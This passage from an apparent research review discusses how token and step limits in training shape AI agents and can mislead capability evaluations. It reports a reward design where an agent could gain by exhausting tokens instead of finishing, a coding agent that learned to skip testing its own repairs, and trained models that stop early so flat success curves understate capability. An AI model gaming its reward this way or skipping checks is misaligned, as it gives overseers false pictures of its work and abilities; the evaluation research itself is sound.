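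The fixed penalty of −0.5 could let an agent on course for a very unsafe result earn more by using up its tokens than by finishing. If all checklist items count equally, a finished run that meets a share p of them earns 2p − 1, which is below −0.5 when p is less than a quarter. The penalty is also the same for a slow but careful agent as for one that rambles. Even so, the method reduced the average risk score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 52.7% to 15.9% with only a small loss in its ability to use tools.

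Loye and colleagues also limited each training conversation to four turns. The late breakdowns in Vending-Bench took hundreds of messages to develop, so four-turn training can't reward or penalise such behaviour.

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a coding agent that earned 1 if its submitted repair passed the tests and 0 otherwise. During training, another model kept improving the scaffold. It added search tools that return less text, to save context, and reminders to keep some steps for checking and submitting the repair. Later in training, the agent tested its own repairs less often, despite having a testing tool and reminders to use it. The scaffold then began to run related tests automatically to compensate. Skipping tests saves steps, so a step limit may encourage it, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

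The trained model scored 4.7 to 7.7 points lower on three software benchmarks when it was evaluated without the added tools and reminders. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reminders about steps from that of the other tools. Still, an evaluator who puts every model into the same simple scaffold, as AISI did, may take away help that a model relied on in training.

### Reading a flat success curve

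Suppose a developer trains an agent with a limit of 60 steps, and an evaluator later allows 150. If the success curve rises until about step 60 and then stays flat, the remaining tasks may be too hard for the model, or the model may have learned to end its work within 60 steps.

In the single-answer results, the Qwen model trained under the 4,000-token cap scored 48.1% with both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, which counts as a plateau under AISI's rule. The base model gained 12.8 points over the same range, so the plateau is specific to one trained version, and 48% isn't the most that a model of this size can achieve.

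Checking for cut-off runs in the test wouldn't reveal the problem. With 64,000 tokens, only about 1% of the trained model's answers hit the limit, so the cut-off audit by Wang and colleagues would give at most about 0.01 and raise no flag, although the model had lost 30 points. Answer length is a better clue. If a curve flattens soon after the training cap and most runs end far below the test budget, the evaluator should suspect the training cap. This check requires the developer to disclose the cap. Testing an earlier version of the model at the same budgets would help confirm the suspicion.

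None of these experiments tested whether agents internalize a budget in the same way. In AISI's experiments, the models' scores on Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising at the token caps, so any limits used in training didn't prevent the models from benefiting from very long runs. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, which a short training cap could explain as well as a lack of ability could. Such a cap might also explain why some agents on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench stopped with time left.

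The cause of a flat curve matters most to an evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could do with the model. If the curve is flat because of the model's training cap, further training with a larger cap might make it rise again, and anyone who has the model's weights could try that.
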